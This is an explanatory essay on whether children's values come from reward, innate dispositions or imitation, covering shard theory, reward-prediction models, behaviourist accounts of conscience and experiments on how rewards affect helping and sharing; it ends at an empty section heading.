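# How much reinforcement, innate moral dispositions and imitation each shape children's values

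## What it would mean for values to be learned by reward

Moral development is the process by which children come to care about other people, fairness and rules. Psychologists generally agree that it requires both a human brain and years among other people, but they disagree about the mechanism. Some attribute it mainly to reward and punishment, others to evolved dispositions, and others to the way children copy people and work out what those people expect. Since 2022, a few researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence pursue the goals its makers intend, have revived the reward account in a new form called shard theory.

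A three-year-old girl gives half her biscuit to her brother. Her father may have praised her for sharing last week, which made her more likely to do it again. Children her age may be disposed to share, much as they are disposed to walk, and the praise may have had little effect. She may have copied an older cousin. Or she may have worked out a rule, that people who have food give some to people who have none, and applied it to a case nobody had shown her. The act alone doesn't show which explanation is true, and more than one may apply. For example, a disposition to enjoy other people's pleasure might be what makes praise rewarding.

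A value, in the sense used here, is a lasting influence on what a person chooses or approves of, so sharing one biscuit is not yet a value. The girl values sharing if she shares on most days, including when no adult is watching, and minds when her brother keeps everything for himself.

### Three claims about reward

People who say that children learn their values by reward may mean different things. The strongest version of the claim is that values come from external reinforcement, meaning the praise, prizes, scolding and punishment that other people give a child for her behavior. On this view, a child shares because adults have rewarded her for sharing, and she would grab instead if they had rewarded that.

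In another version, the reward is a signal in the child's brain that strengthens whatever led to it. A sweet taste, a warm hand or her brother's smile might trigger the signal without anybody having decided to reward her. If her brother smiles when she shares, and his smile triggers the signal, she would learn to share even if her parents were indifferent to sharing. Praise works only if it triggers the signal too.

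Another, descriptive claim is that whatever a child ends up caring about, someone can write down a reward function and a learning rule that would have produced it. This may well be true, but it is compatible with any account of how the child came to care about it.

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems modelled on the brain, distinguishes external reinforcement from internal reward. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (2023), he holds that genes predict a good deal of adult personality while ordinary differences in parenting predict little, and also that people acquire their goals by reinforcement learning during their lives. These beliefs conflict only if parents control the reward, and he thinks they mostly don't. He compares the enjoyment a child might get from defiant thoughts with parents' praise for good behaviour. The enjoyment immediately follows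 the defiant thought, is always rewarding, and might come 3,000 times a day. The praise comes a few times a day, sometimes follows a misdeed that nobody noticed, and may not please the child at all. These numbers are illustrative, but the comparison doesn't depend on their being exact. Byrnes admits that nobody knows what innate reward function would make defiance enjoyable. He adds that learning continues after childhood, so a habit that was rewarded around one's parents can give way to others that are rewarded among friends or at work.

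Evidence against external reinforcement is fairly easy to get, because an experimenter can count, add or withhold praise and prizes. Internal reward is harder to test. If a child shares and gets nothing visible in return, someone who thinks internal reward teaches values can always suppose that sharing felt good to her. A value that appeared without a rewarding event before it, or later reversed without a new one, would count against that view, but only if someone had specified in advance what triggers the internal reward.

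No behaviour could count against the descriptive claim in its bare form. Quintin Pope, one of the two originators of shard theory, made this point in a 2023 interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP. He recalled the classic objection to utility theories that anything, even a brick, can be described as maximising some utility function, a numerical score for how good each outcome is. Similarly, if we assign a reward of 1 to whatever the girl does and 0 to everything else, she maximises reward whether she shares the biscuit, eats it or throws it. Evidence can test only a particular model that specifies beforehand what counts as reward and how learning proceeds.

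### The arithmetic of reward

Reinforcement learning is learning in which actions or thoughts followed by reward become more likely in similar situations. The simplest model of it keeps a single number, V, for the reward the learner expects, and corrects that number after each experience:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here r is the reward received. The difference r − V is the reward prediction error, or how much better or worse things went than expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the learner corrects at once. This is the simplest form of the Rescorla–Wagner rule. *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning* describes the model as the cornerstone of modern associative learning theory but says it has crucial shortcomings. *Stimulus-Dependent Adjustment of Reward Prediction Error in the Midbrain* applied it to people who received sips of juice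 (r = 1) or tasteless artificial saliva (r = 0).

Suppose the girl expects nothing from sharing, so V = 0, and that each time she shares she gets a smile worth r = 1. Let α be 0.2. The first smile produces an error of 1, and V rises by a fifth of that, to 0.2. The second produces an error of 0.8 and raises V to 0.36, and the third raises it to 0.488. After n smiles V is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.89 after ten. She learns less from each smile than from the one before, and nothing from a smile she fully expects. If the smiles stop after the third, V falls to 0.39 the next time she shares and to 0.31 the time after that. On its own, then, the rule predicts that a habit built by reward fades when the reward stops, which makes it hard to explain lasting values this way. A defender of internal reward can reply that the girl still rewards herself for sharing after the smiles stop.

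V is a forecast of reward. Engineers call it a "value", but it differs from a value in the everyday sense, because the girl can approve of sharing while expecting nothing from it. The model also needs a further rule, such as "usually pick the act with the higher V", to turn forecasts into actions.

The fuller Rescorla–Wagner model gives each cue in a situation its own weight and adds the weights to forecast the reward. Suppose the girl has only ever shared in the kitchen with her father there. After the first smile, the kitchen and her father each have a weight of 0.2, so the forecast is 0.4. After the second, each has a weight of 0.32. The weights eventually settle at 0.5 each, so in the kitchen without her father she expects half as much reward as when he is there. A habit learned by reward therefore depends on the circumstances in which it was rewarded, and a child who learned to share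 while her father watched may share less once he leaves the room.

In a later family of models, temporal-difference learning, changes in expected reward can drive learning as well as reward itself. The error becomes r + γV′ − V, where V′ is the forecast at the next moment and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts future reward. A signal that regularly precedes reward then gains some of the reward's power to reinforce behavior. Pope gives the example of a dog whose trainer makes a sound before every treat until the sound itself becomes rewarding. Praise such as "good girl" may become rewarding to children in the same way, though it is disputed whether approval must first be paired with other rewards.

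Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, review the discovery that dopamine neurons in the midbrain show activity strikingly similar to the errors in temporal-difference models. They rank the idea among the most influential in neuroscience, "although not without controversy". Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations*, note that some predictions of the temporal-difference account conflict with experimental results. *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains* (2025) reports that dopamine is critical to learning about events that carry no reward. A burst of dopamine while a child learns to share would therefore not prove that the child was learning from reward.

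An experiment on rats poses a more direct problem for the simple rule. As Pope describes it on AXRP, researchers sprayed extremely salty water into rats' mouths, and the rats learned to avoid the sprayer. The researchers then injected a compound that imitates severe salt deprivation, and the rats went straight to the sprayer. Under the update rule, V should have stayed low until the rats experienced a pleasant spray, and they had not yet had one. Pope's explanation is that an innate circuit had learned to link the sprayer with salt in the mouth, and that a hard-wired switch makes anything linked in this way attractive when the body lacks salt. He does not think this refutes the reward account of human values, but the account must now include an evolved switch, as well as the history of reward, to explain what an animal wants.

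### Learning with no reward in it

Children also learn a great deal without reward. In self-supervised learning, the learner predicts what will come next and corrects the prediction against what does, so no one has to supply the right answer. *Shard Theory* (Udell, 2022), an overview by a researcher then working on the theory, gives the example of guessing what lies at the edge of one's vision before turning to look.

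The girl could learn about her brother in this way. Let p be her estimate of the chance that he smiles when he gets half a biscuit, and let x be 1 when he does and 0 when he doesn't. Then p ← p + α(x − p), and with α at 0.2 and a smile every time, p climbs through 0.2, 0.36 and 0.488, exactly as V did. But p is only a belief about her brother, and it would be just as useful to a child who liked to see him cry. The same equation can describe learning about rewards, about people, and about whom to believe, so a good fit to it does not establish that reward was at work. *Catecholaminergic modulation of meta-learning* ran two copies of it side by side, one for what participants had experienced to be correct and the other for what they inferred about the reliability of a recommendation.

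Udell argues that a capable learner needs to learn from both prediction and reward, since reward is too rare to train a complex network from a random start. Prediction builds a picture of the world, and reward determines which parts matter to the learner. Shard theory adopts this division between prediction and reward.

### Shard theory and the juice pouch

In *The shard theory of human values* (2022), Pope and Alex Turner argue that crude innate reward circuits, acting on a brain that learns nearly everything else, are enough to produce the values people have. They define a value very broadly, as any contextual influence on a person's decisions. Reaching for juice when it is in sight qualifies, and so does refusing a bribe. It is much easier to show that babies acquire values in this sense by reward than to show that they acquire lasting standards that also govern what they approve of in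 others.

They make three assumptions about the brain. The first is that the cortex, the outer layer that does much of the perceiving and planning, starts out more or less randomly wired in its local detail. The second is that the brain builds a model of the world through self-supervised learning. The third is that it also does reinforcement learning, driven by innate circuits that respond to simple things such as sugar on the tongue. The first assumption rests on an argument about what genes can specify. Taste buds are in the same place in everybody, so evolution can wire a reward to them. But the concept of sharing forms after birth, in no predictable place in the brain, so it is hard to see how genes could wire a reward to it.

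By 2023, Pope had softened his position somewhat. On AXRP he said that genes specify some brain regions more than others, that infants probably have a built-in tendency to look at faces, and that the brain's layout and noisiness also affect what it learns. He denied believing in a blank slate. He thinks genes shape values chiefly by shaping the reward circuits, which is his answer to the objection that values are heritable. Each of these additions moves shard theory closer to moderate nativism, the view that important parts of moral thought are organised before experience.

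The main example in the 2022 post is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. Suppose her genes build a circuit that issues a reward when she is hungry and her taste buds detect sugar. When she happens to get the pouch to her mouth, the circuit fires, and her brain strengthens the computations that led to the reward, a step called credit assignment. The next time she sees a pouch, she is a little more likely to reach for it. So far this is barely more than a reflex to move her arm when a pouch is in view.

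Meanwhile she is building a model of the room through prediction, and in time she can represent a pouch that is behind her. She happens to turn round and sees it, and the old reflex gets her the juice. This time the reward also strengthens turning round when she thinks the juice is behind her. After many such episodes she has a set of habits, and later plans, that all tend to lead her to juice. Pope and Turner call this a shard, a set of decision influences that grew from similar past reward events and is active in similar situations. Shards can form even if credit assignment is crude. Udell imagines a rule that strengthens whatever was running in the last thirty seconds but not just before. It would also strengthen stray twitches, but only a little overall, because they don't reliably lead to sugar.

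Pope and Turner think the baby ends up wanting juice rather than reward itself. Credit assignment can strengthen only the computations that took part in her decision. Those were something like "there's the juice, grab it", and included no thought about her reward circuit. They also consider an adult who likes juice and knows that a wire in her brain could fire the sugar circuit directly. Her liking for juice gives her no reason to want the wire, and some reason to refuse it, since she would drink less juice afterwards. By the same reasoning, a mechanism that runs on reward need not produce selfish motives. If reward taught the girl in the biscuit example to make her brother happy, she may now care about him and give no thought to her own glow.

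Wolfram Schultz, a physiologist at Cambridge, draws something close to the opposite lesson from dopamine. Schultz (2024), in *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization*, describes a ratchet in which a better-than-expected reward raises the expectation, so getting the same dopamine response again takes a still better reward, and the animal moves towards better and better ones. Monkeys and rodents also repeat behaviour that excites their dopamine neurons directly, by electrical current or by light. This is at least a warning that animals do come to want such stimulation once they have experienced it. Pope and Turner's argument concerns someone who has not, and Udell's parallel is the many people who avoid heroin because they foresee what it would do to everything else they care about. Their slogan that humans are not reward-maximisers is safer as a claim about what people plan for than about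 where repeated reward pushes them.

### From juice to kindness

To explain how a child comes to care about others as well as juice, the theory needs a reward that other people's welfare can trigger. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, uses a friend's smile. In its example, the smile activates the reward system, which reinforces the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. This forms a "friendship-shard" that is active when the friend is near.

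Pope and Turner apply the idea to the philosopher Peter Singer's well-known puzzle. Most people would ruin their clothes to save a child drowning in front of them, but few give what the clothes cost to save a child far away. Pope and Turner suggest that the genome may build a crude smile-detector into the reward system. People would then find that helping children and keeping them safe tends to make the children smile, and would come to care about both. Since nearly all of those smiles happened face to face, people would care most about children in front of them and weakly about children they have only read about.

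This neat explanation depends heavily on a hypothetical circuit. If children have an innate reward for other people's happiness, it is not very surprising that reinforcement learning makes them kind, and it is fair to ask whether the moral content came from learning or evolution. A circuit that detects smiles would also reward flattery, and it doesn't obviously explain why a child objects to a cheat who is smiling. Pope himself says on AXRP that blind people hardly differ from sighted people in their morals, which he takes as a sign that human values form reliably from quite different experiences. It is also a reason to doubt that a visual circuit contributes much, unless laughter, voices and touch can serve the same purpose.

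Pope and Turner acknowledge that their post leaves out imitation, moral reflection and cultural osmosis, the way people absorb values from those around them. These are large omissions in the case of the girl with the biscuit, who may have been copying a cousin or working out a rule. Udell raises another difficulty. Older people get better at seeing which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes years later and with no new reward or punishment, but a crude innate circuit should not improve as its owner grows wiser. He allows that such explanatory failures might well falsify the theory. Pope concedes that most of the theory's successes are retrodictions, fits to facts that everyone already knew, but he thinks it does rule some things out. For example, no innate reward circuit bears on sunflowers, so the theory gives no reason for people to be generally anxious around tall ones, and they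 are not.

Its inference about babies is the most open to challenge. If the cortex starts out nearly random and values grow from reward events, a newborn has reflexes and reward circuits but nothing recognisable as a value. A nativist expects at least the beginnings of moral preference very early in life.

### Where the explanations come apart

If babies or toddlers help before anyone has rewarded them for it, external reinforcement cannot be the source of that behavior. Internal reward is harder to rule out, because a baby a few months old has already had many rewarding moments with other people. Early helping is therefore strong evidence against praise as the source, but only weak evidence against learning in general.

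Experimenters can also add a reward and then remove it, and the update rule makes a definite prediction about what happens. Suppose the smile is worth 1, V has settled at 1, and the girl now also gets a sticker worth 1 each time she shares. V rises towards 2. When the stickers stop, V falls back towards 1 but never below 1. If children who have received prizes end up sharing less than they did before the prizes began, something besides the update rule is affecting how much they share. They may have concluded, for instance, that sharing is a job people do for pay.

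Learning without reward would point to copying or inference. A girl who watches her cousin share, gets nothing for watching, and then shares herself has changed her behaviour although no reward of her own has altered V. One can reply that resembling other people is itself rewarding, but that claim needs a test that doesn't use the copying itself as evidence. Inference should generalize further than copying. A child who copied the cousin may break the biscuit just as he did, including any unnecessary movements, while a child who inferred a rule should also share grapes, share with strangers, and protest when somebody else keeps everything.

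If parents' rewards form children's values, children raised in the same home, including adopted children, should have more similar values than their genes alone would produce. The same is true if children copy their parents, so this similarity could not show whether reward or imitation was responsible. Similar values among genetic relatives raised apart would be equally consistent with an evolved disposition that varies from person to person and with Byrnes's account, in which people inherit different reward functions and each person learns from their own.

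## The behaviourist account of conscience and why it lost ground

Behaviourists were psychologists who, from about 1913, tried to explain conduct by observable events and past learning. They were the firmest supporters of the claim that other people's rewards and punishments form a child's values. They had little trouble explaining why a child behaves well in front of her parents, but found it harder to explain why she restrains herself when nobody is watching. Eysenck (1980), in *The Development of Morality in Adolescence*, observed that few people would commit a crime in front of a policeman, and asked what stops them once he has gone. He argued that it can't simply be knowing that society disapproves, since criminals know that too.

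### Conscience as conditioned fear

Eysenck argued that conscience is a conditioned response, like the ones Ivan Pavlov found in dogs. Pavlov's dogs heard a signal before each meal, and after enough meals the signal alone made them salivate. For a child, the misdeed is the signal, a scolding or a slap replaces the food, and fear replaces the salivation. Eysenck thought that thousands of these pairings make the fear very strong. Adults also call quite different acts "naughty" or "wicked", and he believed the shared label helps the fear spread from one act to the others. Raine, in *Classical conditioning, arousal, and crime*, gives the example of a small child who gets into trouble for taking a cookie from the kitchen. After this happens several times, even the thought of stealing a cookie makes the child uneasy.

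The American psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer explained how fear could teach a child to hold back, and Solomon (1964), in *Punishment*, built on his explanation. Suppose the girl with the biscuit reaches for her brother's half and her father shouts. Just before the shout she saw the biscuit close up and felt her arm stretch out, so those sensations become frightening. The next time she starts to reach, the fear returns, even if her father is out of the house. If she pulls back, the fear drops, and the relief makes her more likely to pull back again.

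The expectation of punishment partly explains why restraint lasts. A habit rewarded with smiles should fade once the smiles stop, but a girl who always pulls her hand back to avoid being shouted at never finds out that nobody would have shouted, so she keeps expecting it.

Other behaviourists put more weight on how parents respond to ordinary conduct. John B. Watson, who founded the movement, told parents in a 1928 manual to ration hugs and kisses because he believed free affection trained children to be dependent. B. F. Skinner later gave the idea its standard form, in which acts that have rewarding consequences become more frequent. On his view, the girl shares because her sharing has been rewarded, and her conscience comes from what her community has rewarded and punished.

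Skinner and Mowrer disagreed about punishment. In an experiment Skinner published in 1938, a lever slapped rats on the paw when they pressed it. They pressed less for a while but ended up pressing as many times as rats that had not been slapped. Skinner concluded that punishment suppresses behaviour only temporarily, and nobody uses it in his utopian novel, *Walden Two*. He also worried about its side effects. Epstein (1985), in *Positive Side Effects of Reinforcement*, lists attacks on the punisher and debilitating emotions among them, and notes that Skinner preferred to reward behaviour incompatible with the unwanted act.

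Solomon rejected Skinner's conclusion, which implied that punishment is a poor foundation for a conscience, and called its scientific basis "shabby". According to Solomon, the effect of an electric shock on a rewarded habit ranges from none to permanent suppression as the shock's strength rises from about 0.1 to 4 milliamperes. The effect also depends on whether the animal has another way to get what it wants. John Whiting and Mowrer rewarded rats for taking one route to food, then punished them for taking it, and then opened a new route. The rats never went back to the old one. A mild scolding may therefore restrain a child more if the parent also offers an alternative, such as a different biscuit.

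### Puppies, toys and the timing of punishment

Unlike a general belief in discipline, Mowrer's account predicts that whatever a child is doing and feeling when punished will become frightening. If a father shouts as his daughter reaches for a biscuit, she should learn to hold back. If he shouts after she has eaten it, the fear should attach mainly to having eaten it, so she will take the next one and feel bad afterwards.

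Solomon's laboratory tried this on puppies. In early observations, the researchers swatted puppies with a newspaper for eating horsemeat and rewarded them for eating dry pellets. Puppies trained this way would starve rather than eat the horsemeat, even when they had no other food. In 1968 Solomon and two colleagues published a controlled experiment in which they swatted some puppies as soon as they touched the meat, others after 5 seconds and others after 15. All of them learned to leave the meat alone while the experimenter sat beside it. Then the experimenter left the hungry puppies alone with a large dish of meat and only a few pellets. On average, the puppies that had been swatted immediately held out for about two weeks of daily tests, the 5-second group for about eight days and the 15-second group for about three minutes.

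Justin Aronfreed and Arthur Reber (1965) adapted the procedure for schoolboys. On each trial a boy saw two toys, one attractive and one dull, and the experimenter asked him to pick one up and talk about it. If he chose the attractive toy, the experimenter told him that it was for older boys. Some boys heard this as they reached, and others only after they had picked the toy up. The experimenter then made an excuse and left the boy alone with a new pair of toys. Boys who had heard the reprimand early were far less likely to touch the attractive one. Ross Parke and Richard Walters (1967) used a loud noise as the punishment with boys of about six to eight, and found that early punishment and louder noise both made the boys more restrained when left alone with the toys.

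These experiments are good because the researchers assigned the timing and measured what children did when they believed themselves alone, and because the result was not obvious beforehand. Research on animals also supports the idea that the punished act itself matters. Church (1963) reviewed the evidence and concluded that a painful event suppresses an act more when it depends on that act than when it comes regardless of what the animal does. The effect of delay is less simple than it appeared in the experiments with puppies. Cohen (1968) varied both the delay and the strength of shocks to rats and found that the effect of each depended on the other. With stronger shocks, some rats gave up the punished response gradually and others abruptly.

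Leaving a toy alone for a few minutes is far from having a conscience. Moffitt (1982), in *Relevance to Delinquency/Deterrence of the Learning Theory Model of Punishment*, quotes Aronfreed's own warning that most such experiments have children choose between a correct toy and a forbidden one, which is a poor test of whether punishment can hold back something a child strongly wants to do. Also, if a 15-second delay in punishment can ruin the lesson, most parental punishment should be nearly useless, because parents often learn about a misdeed minutes or hours later. Either ordinary discipline contributes very little to conscience, or something else makes it work despite the delay.

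### Do antisocial people condition poorly?

Eysenck's version also implies that people who acquire conditioned fear slowly should have weaker consciences. Researchers have tested this by playing a tone a few seconds before a loud noise or an electric shock and measuring how much the person's skin sweats at the tone. Raine reports that 12 of the 14 studies in a 1978 review found weaker conditioning in psychopaths, criminals or delinquents than in comparison groups. Six later studies all found some sign of this too. In one of them, psychopathic gamblers could say that the tone came before the unpleasant event, but their skin didn't react to the tone. This fits Eysenck's view that knowing a rule is different from fearing to break it.

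Most of these studies compared people who were already antisocial with people who were not, so they can't show that weak conditioning came before the antisocial behaviour. The results also depend on the home. Raine and his supervisor Peter Venables tested 101 schoolboys and found that antisocial boys from higher social classes conditioned poorly, while those from lower social classes conditioned well. Eysenck had predicted something like this, because he thought a child of thieves who conditions easily will learn to be a good thief. But social class is at best an indirect measure of whether parents approve of stealing, as Raine accepts. If good conditioning can produce either an honest child or a thief, researchers can't use the theory to predict how a particular child will turn out without a direct record of what that child's home punishes.

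Eysenck also noted that adopted children resemble their biological parents in criminal conduct but hardly resemble their adoptive parents. He explained this by saying that children inherit how easily they condition. That may be so, but the weak resemblance to adoptive parents is a problem for a theory that gives their scolding a large role. His historical argument is weaker still. He claimed that crime had risen in rich countries because parents and teachers had become permissive, but many other things changed over the same thirty years.

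### Honest in one place and dishonest in another

The largest early study of children's conduct seemed to favour a learning account. In the late 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave roughly 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. In one test the children marked their own papers with an answer key after the researchers had secretly copied their answers. Other tests used party games, athletic contests, homework and coins that the children thought nobody would count.

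Few children were consistently honest or consistently dishonest. The average correlation between one test of honesty and another was about 0.23, so results on one test accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation between children on another. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty is largely a set of habits tied to specific situations. A behaviourist would expect this, because a child whose teacher catches cheating but whose friends admire it should be honest in arithmetic and dishonest at games.

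The finding fits Skinner's account better than Eysenck's. If labels like "naughty" merged thousands of fears into one general conscience, a child who feared cheating in class should also have feared it on the sports field. More than fifty years later, Moffitt looked for studies of whether punishing one kind of misconduct reduces other kinds, and found none in animals or people.

The low correlation is also less damaging to the idea of character than it looks, because any single test is a noisy measure. If tests correlate 0.23 on average, the total score on ten of them should correlate with the total on ten similar ones at about (10 × 0.23) / (1 + 9 × 0.23), or 0.75. Roger Burton reanalysed some of the original data in 1963 and found a modest general tendency towards honesty. So children differ in how honest they are overall, but it is hard to predict from this how a child will behave in any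 one situation.

### Reasons can replace good timing

Later versions of the timing experiments soon cast doubt on the theory that the original ones had supported. Aronfreed and Parke each ran versions in which the adult gave a reason along with the punishment, for example that the toy might break. With a reason, late punishment worked much better, and in Parke's experiment the advantage of early punishment largely disappeared. If children held back because the sensation of reaching made them afraid, giving a reason should not have made so much difference.

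Behaviourists could reply that words are stimuli too, and that a reason given during punishment reminds the child of the forbidden act, so the child comes to fear the act. In rats, a signal that fills the gap between an act and a delayed shock can make the shock about as effective as an immediate one. Moffitt similarly suggests that language may help young offenders connect a punishment with something they did long before. A parent's "no" may also work because punishment has followed it in the past.

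This reply accounts for the delay but leaves out the content of the reason. A rat learns nothing about other levers from a signal, but a child who hears that a toy might break can work out that she should also be careful with a glass and that she can handle a rubber ball as she likes. A conditioning account would have to explain why her fear spreads only to breakable things, and the obvious explanation is that she has understood the reason. Moffitt also cites the legal scholar Johannes Andenaes, who pointed out that people, unlike confused rats, usually know about a rule and its penalty before anyone punishes them.

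### Children judge as well as act

While behaviourists studied what children do, Jean Piaget studied how they judge what others do. In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), he described telling Swiss children about a boy who accidentally breaks fifteen cups by opening a door, and another who breaks one cup while trying to get at some jam. Younger children often thought the boy who broke fifteen cups was naughtier, while older ones usually blamed the boy who was after the jam, because of what he was trying to do. Piaget thought this change came largely from playing and arguing with other children as equals, and that adult authority could delay it, since adults often get angry about how much damage was done.

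In the late 1950s, Lawrence Kohlberg gave 72 boys from the Chicago area dilemmas such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. He scored their reasons and largely ignored whether they said yes or no. A boy might oppose the theft because the man would go to prison, or because a society can't function if people ignore its laws. Kohlberg arranged the reasons in six stages. He and his colleagues reinterviewed many of the boys over about twenty years and found that the participants moved up through the stages roughly in order and seldom slipped back. He took this as evidence that children construct moral ideas as they meet problems their old ideas can't handle. He also cited Hartshorne and May's results to argue against schools' attempts to drill pupils in separate virtues.

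One behaviourist reply to Piaget is that parents punish deliberate harm more severely than accidents, so children learn to tell them apart. Albert Bandura also reported that children changed their judgements after hearing adults judge differently. Behaviourists replied to Kohlberg that people can talk well about morality without acting on it, since the criminals Eysenck wrote about could have explained why theft is wrong. They also noted that schools reward pupils for increasingly sophisticated answers.

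A child can reason well about stealing and still steal, so Kohlberg's interviews can't replace the timing experiments as evidence about conduct. But a value, as defined earlier, includes what a person approves of, and conditioned fear explains approval poorly. The girl may be angry when a stranger cheats her brother, though nobody has punished her for that stranger's behaviour and she isn't tempted to copy it. Piaget's timetable also needed correction, because later experiments found that even three-year-olds consider intentions when the story makes them plain. That finding gives no particular support to the view that punishment trains conscience.

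### When "reinforcement" explains everything

Noam Chomsky objected to the explanation itself in his 1959 review of *Verbal Behavior*, in which Skinner tried to explain language by the same principles as lever-pressing. Chomsky accepted that "reinforcement" has a definite meaning in the laboratory, where the experimenter delivers a food pellet and counts the presses that follow. Outside the laboratory, he argued, Skinner used the word for almost anything: a person who talks to himself is reinforcing himself, and a writer may be reinforced by readers he will never meet. In this sense, "she did it because it was reinforcing" means little more than "she did it because she wanted to."

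The charge also applies to morality. If a child shares without being praised, a behaviourist can always say that she shared because she enjoyed it. If she regrets sharing, the behaviourist can say that some earlier reinforcement outweighed the regret.

Behaviourists had a better answer than their critics often allow. Paul Meehl had argued in 1950 that the law of reinforcement isn't circular if one identifies a reinforcer in one task and then uses it to predict behaviour in another. For example, an experimenter could test whether a girl will press a button to make her brother smile. If she will, his smile should also strengthen new habits, such as putting toys away. If it doesn't, the claim is wrong. Kenneth MacCorquodale added in 1970 that Chomsky had treated Skinner's account of language as a finished theory, although Skinner had offered it as a hypothesis to be tested later.

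Meehl's answer rescues the concept, but only for people who do the extra experiment. Explanations of conscience by self-reinforcement mostly skipped it.

### What survived

Psychologists gave up the claim that conditioning was enough to produce a conscience, but the evidence against that claim did not show that conditioning is unreal. People do learn to fear things that have come before pain, and the timing experiments remain evidence that punishment can change what a child does when alone.

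Behavioural methods did best in the clinic, where the aim is usually to change one behaviour. In 1938 Mowrer and his wife Willie Mae described a treatment for bedwetting in which moisture on a pad sets off a bell that wakes the child, and doctors still recommend alarms based on it. Therapists treat phobias by having people approach what they fear until the fear subsides. In token economies, residents of an institution earn tokens for good conduct and exchange them for privileges. Eysenck reported that token economies cut reoffending among young offenders by "something like 50%" compared with a control group, though he gave no details of the trials. Later researchers ran randomised trials of programmes that teach parents to use praise and consistent consequences. Others found that prizes can reduce a child's interest in what she already liked doing.

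## What praise, prizes and punishment do to children's conduct

Giving a girl a sticker each time she shares may have different effects on how she behaves while the stickers last, after they stop, and with a child she has just met. A parent who wants a peaceful car journey needs good conduct only while the reward lasts, but a value should outlast the reward and carry over to new situations.

### Certificates for drawing

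Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett (1973) chose 51 children at a Californian nursery school who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised 18 of them a "Good Player" certificate for drawing pictures. Another 18 got the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and the other 15 got nothing. One to two weeks later, the pens were out again during free play. Children who had been promised a certificate spent about 9 per cent of their time with the pens, compared with 18 per cent for those who got a surprise and 17 per cent for those who got nothing.

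A simple reinforcement account has trouble explaining this result, because children in both certificate groups drew and then received a reward. If anything, the surprise certificate should have strengthened drawing more, since it produced a larger prediction error. Lepper and his colleagues argued that promising a prize to a child who already enjoys drawing gives her a second, more conspicuous reason to draw. On their account, she concludes that she draws for prizes, so she sees less reason to draw when none is offered. Psychologists call this the overjustification effect. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan instead argue that a promised reward makes people feel controlled, and that people lose interest in what they feel pushed to do.

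### Toys for helping and gifts for sharing

In *Extrinsic Rewards Undermine Altruistic Tendencies in 20-Month-Olds* (2008), Warneken and Tomasello tested whether rewards make toddlers less likely to help. An adult at a desk dropped a pen or a paper ball and strained to reach it. When toddlers handed it back, the adult gave some of them a cube that worked a jingling machine, thanked and praised others, and took the object from the rest without a word. After helping five times, each child had nine more chances to help, now with no response from the adult and with an attractive musical toy in the opposite corner. Children who had received no response helped 89 per cent of the time, those who had been praised 81 per cent, and those who had been given cubes 53 per cent.

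While the rewards lasted, they made no visible difference. Children needed an average of 6.2 chances to help five times when rewarded with cubes, 5.3 when praised and 6.1 when given nothing, so there was little room for improvement. Older children may respond more to an offer. *Preschoolers' Helping Motivations* (2021) describes an experiment by Guttmann and colleagues in which more four- and five-year-olds helped after hearing that they would get a reward. The paper attributes the contrast with the toddlers to timing, because Guttmann's children heard about the reward before they helped. But in Warneken and Tomasello's experiment, the adult also held out the cube before the child helped. A simpler explanation is that Guttmann measured helping while the reward was still on offer.

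Each group had only 12 toddlers, and all were willing helpers because the researchers had excluded children who hadn't helped five times. Ten of the 12 who had received cubes still went on helping at least sometimes.

The closest replications used older children. Richard Fabes and colleagues (1989) found that rewards reduced later helping in schoolchildren, especially those whose mothers approved of using rewards. *Las recompensas extrínsecas y las tendencias altruistas* (2024) repeated the toddler procedure with four-year-olds and reported that no rewarded child stopped helping. This is a weak test, because the groups in the original experiment differed mostly in how often children helped and hardly in whether they stopped altogether.

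Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2016), in *Extrinsic Rewards Diminish Costly Sharing in 3-Year-Olds*, also tested whether the effect spreads to new situations. A child and a puppet pulled a rope together to release marbles, and the child got three while the puppet got one. Some children received a small gift, such as a balloon or a rubber bracelet, each time they made the split equal, while others received praise or a neutral response. When the gifts stopped, children who had received them shared fewer marbles than the others. They also shared less when an adult handed out dice unequally, although nobody had rewarded them for sharing dice. Across two experiments with 96 children in all, those who had received gifts gave up a die once in 96 chances, while the others did so about three times in ten.

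In the first experiment, the puppet gave the gifts and then refused to give more, so the children may have been retaliating. In the second, an adult gave the gifts instead. The effect on marbles was weaker in that experiment and could have been chance (p = 0.075), but it was clear when the researchers combined the two experiments. When children in the second experiment could give away some of six stickers, those who had received gifts gave about as many as the rest but needed more prompting.

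These children fell below children who had never received the extra reward, which the simple update rule doesn't predict. A learning theorist can account for this by adding disappointment to the model. In the 1940s Leo Crespi found that rats switched from a large reward to a small one ran more slowly than rats that had always received the small one. Eisenberger and Cameron, in *Detrimental Effects of Reward* (1996), likewise argue that ordinary conditioning is basic to explaining why rewards sometimes reduce motivation. Disappointment could explain much of what the toddlers did, because the researchers tested them straight after the cubes stopped. It less convincingly explains why children avoided felt-tip pens a week or two later.

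Warneken and Tomasello take their result as evidence that the earliest helping is intrinsically motivated, meaning that children help for its own sake. That seems reasonable, but an intrinsic motive need not be innate. Promised prizes also reduced children's interest in felt-tip pens, which isn't an evolved interest. Ulber and colleagues say they can't tell from their experiments whether the motive to share was present from the start or acquired during the first three years. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* (2021) makes a similar point about helping and reports that current theorists also give weight to children's social experience.

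The experiments also don't rule out internal reward. Tan, Van de Vondervoort and colleagues (2026) found in *Toddlers Are Happier Giving to Others Than to Themselves* that toddlers looked happier after giving than after receiving. If giving feels good, a prize could be interfering with a habit that internal reward maintains.

### How general is the harm?

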